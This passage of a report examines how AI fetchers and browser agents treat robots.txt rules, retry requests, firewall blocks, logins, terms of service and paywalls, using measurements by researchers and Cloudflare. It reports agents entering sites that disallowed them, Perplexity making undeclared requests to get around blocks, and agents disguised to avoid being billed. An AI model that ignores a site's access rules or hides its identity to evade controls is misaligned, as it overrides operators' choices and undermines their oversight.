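| April to June 2025 | 13.26% | All AI bot requests |
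| Late 2025 | 30% | All AI bot fetches |
| Late 2025 | 42% | ChatGPT-User's fetches |
| January to June 2026 | About 15% | Identified page-fetching agents in Europe |

The last figure, which PPC Land (2026) reported in August, has a different denominator, so it doesn't show that compliance improved after 2025. The earlier rise is also hard to interpret, because the figure can rise when sites add rules, even if bots behave as before. For example, if a bot ignores robots.txt completely and a tenth of its fetches go to disallowed pages, its figure is 10%. If sites then add rules until a third of its fetches do, the figure rises to 33%.

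Browser agents seem even less likely than fetchers to follow robots.txt. All six that Fayolle and colleagues tested entered a site whose robots.txt disallowed AI bots. Their developers could argue that Chrome doesn't read the file either.

Since July 2026 Cloudflare has been testing an extra line for robots.txt that covers how content may be used instead of whether it may be accessed. Its strictest setting, `use=immediate`, lets an agent interact with a page but not store or reuse anything from it. That would suit a publisher who accepts a user's visit but objects to a shared copy. But like the rest of the file, the line only states a preference.

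An overloaded site can also ask a visitor to wait, using a standard instruction called Retry-After. When Chen and colleagues sent it with a ten-second delay, none of the three services waited that long and then tried again. OpenAI's fetcher either retried too early or gave up, depending on the error, and Anthropic's gave up. The researchers suggest a new label to show whether a request is needed for an answer or is only exploratory, so that a busy server could answer the necessary requests first.

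### Blocking agents

A firewall can block a visitor it recognises, so it works well against fetchers that identify themselves correctly. When Chen and colleagues returned a "forbidden" error, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers each made one request and stopped, while xAI's made between 4 and 14.

Even when a site successfully blocks an assistant, the assistant may still answer the question using other sites. Cloudflare noticed that when it stopped Perplexity's undeclared requests, Perplexity used other sites and gave less specific answers. A newspaper can protect the details of an exclusive story this way, but a review site that blocks an assistant looking up dishwasher noise may send it to a competitor.

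An agent can also keep giving wrong answers about a page after the site stops blocking it. Chen and colleagues replaced an error with a working page and asked about it again. Anthropic's service kept describing the page as broken for as long as they tested, up to about 11 hours, without checking it again. OpenAI's made no new request for about 25 minutes, and often still reported the old error after fetching the working page.

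Cloudflare's policy change of July 2026 gave many more operators a way to block agents. Customers, including those on its free plan, can now set separate rules for search, agents and training. Cloudflare (2026) counts both chat fetchers and AI-driven browsers as agents, and lets customers block them everywhere, only on pages with advertisements, or not at all. For domains that have joined since 15 September, Cloudflare blocks agents on pages with advertisements by default.

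The same policy gave bots less reason to identify themselves. Cloudflare used to let verified bots in by default. Now a verified bot may enter only where the site's operator allows its category, though Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. The policy's definition of an agent covers Claude driving Chrome, but the firewall can't apply the rule to a visitor it takes for a person. The default is therefore likely to affect mainly fetchers and those browser agents that identify themselves.

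### Logins, terms and payment

A login keeps out any fetcher that has no account and lets the site hold each customer to its terms. It doesn't keep out a local agent working inside a customer's session. The site also loses readers, since many people who follow a link will leave rather than register, and search engines can't show much of what is behind the login.

Terms of service can forbid agents or, like Amazon's, require them to identify themselves. The site has to notice a breach before it can act. It can then close the account, which punishes a customer who may not have known the rule, or go to court, as Amazon did. Amazon's difficulties since an appeals court threw out its injunction in August 2026 show that litigation is slow even for a company with ample resources.

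A site can charge agents instead of serving them for free or refusing them. TollBit runs a paywall that asks AI bots to pay for pages, and bots encountered it about 360% more often in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, though that figure doesn't show how many paid. Wang and colleagues point out that a site has to detect a bot before it can bill it, so the charge falls on agents that identify themselves and gives operators another reason to disguise theirs.

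A site that charges for each fetch also earns nothing from answers that use a shared copy. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reuse pages between customers. A higher price would encourage the companies to keep their copies for longer. Charging for each answer would avoid this, but only the AI company knows how many answers used the page.

Some sites instead reward agents that identify themselves. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, lets agents that sign their requests work faster and do things that unsigned agents can't. This gives developers a reason to identify their agents and leaves shops with fewer visitors to guess about. It suits a business that earns money when an agent places an order, but a publisher that gives agents easier access still needs someone to pay for its articles.
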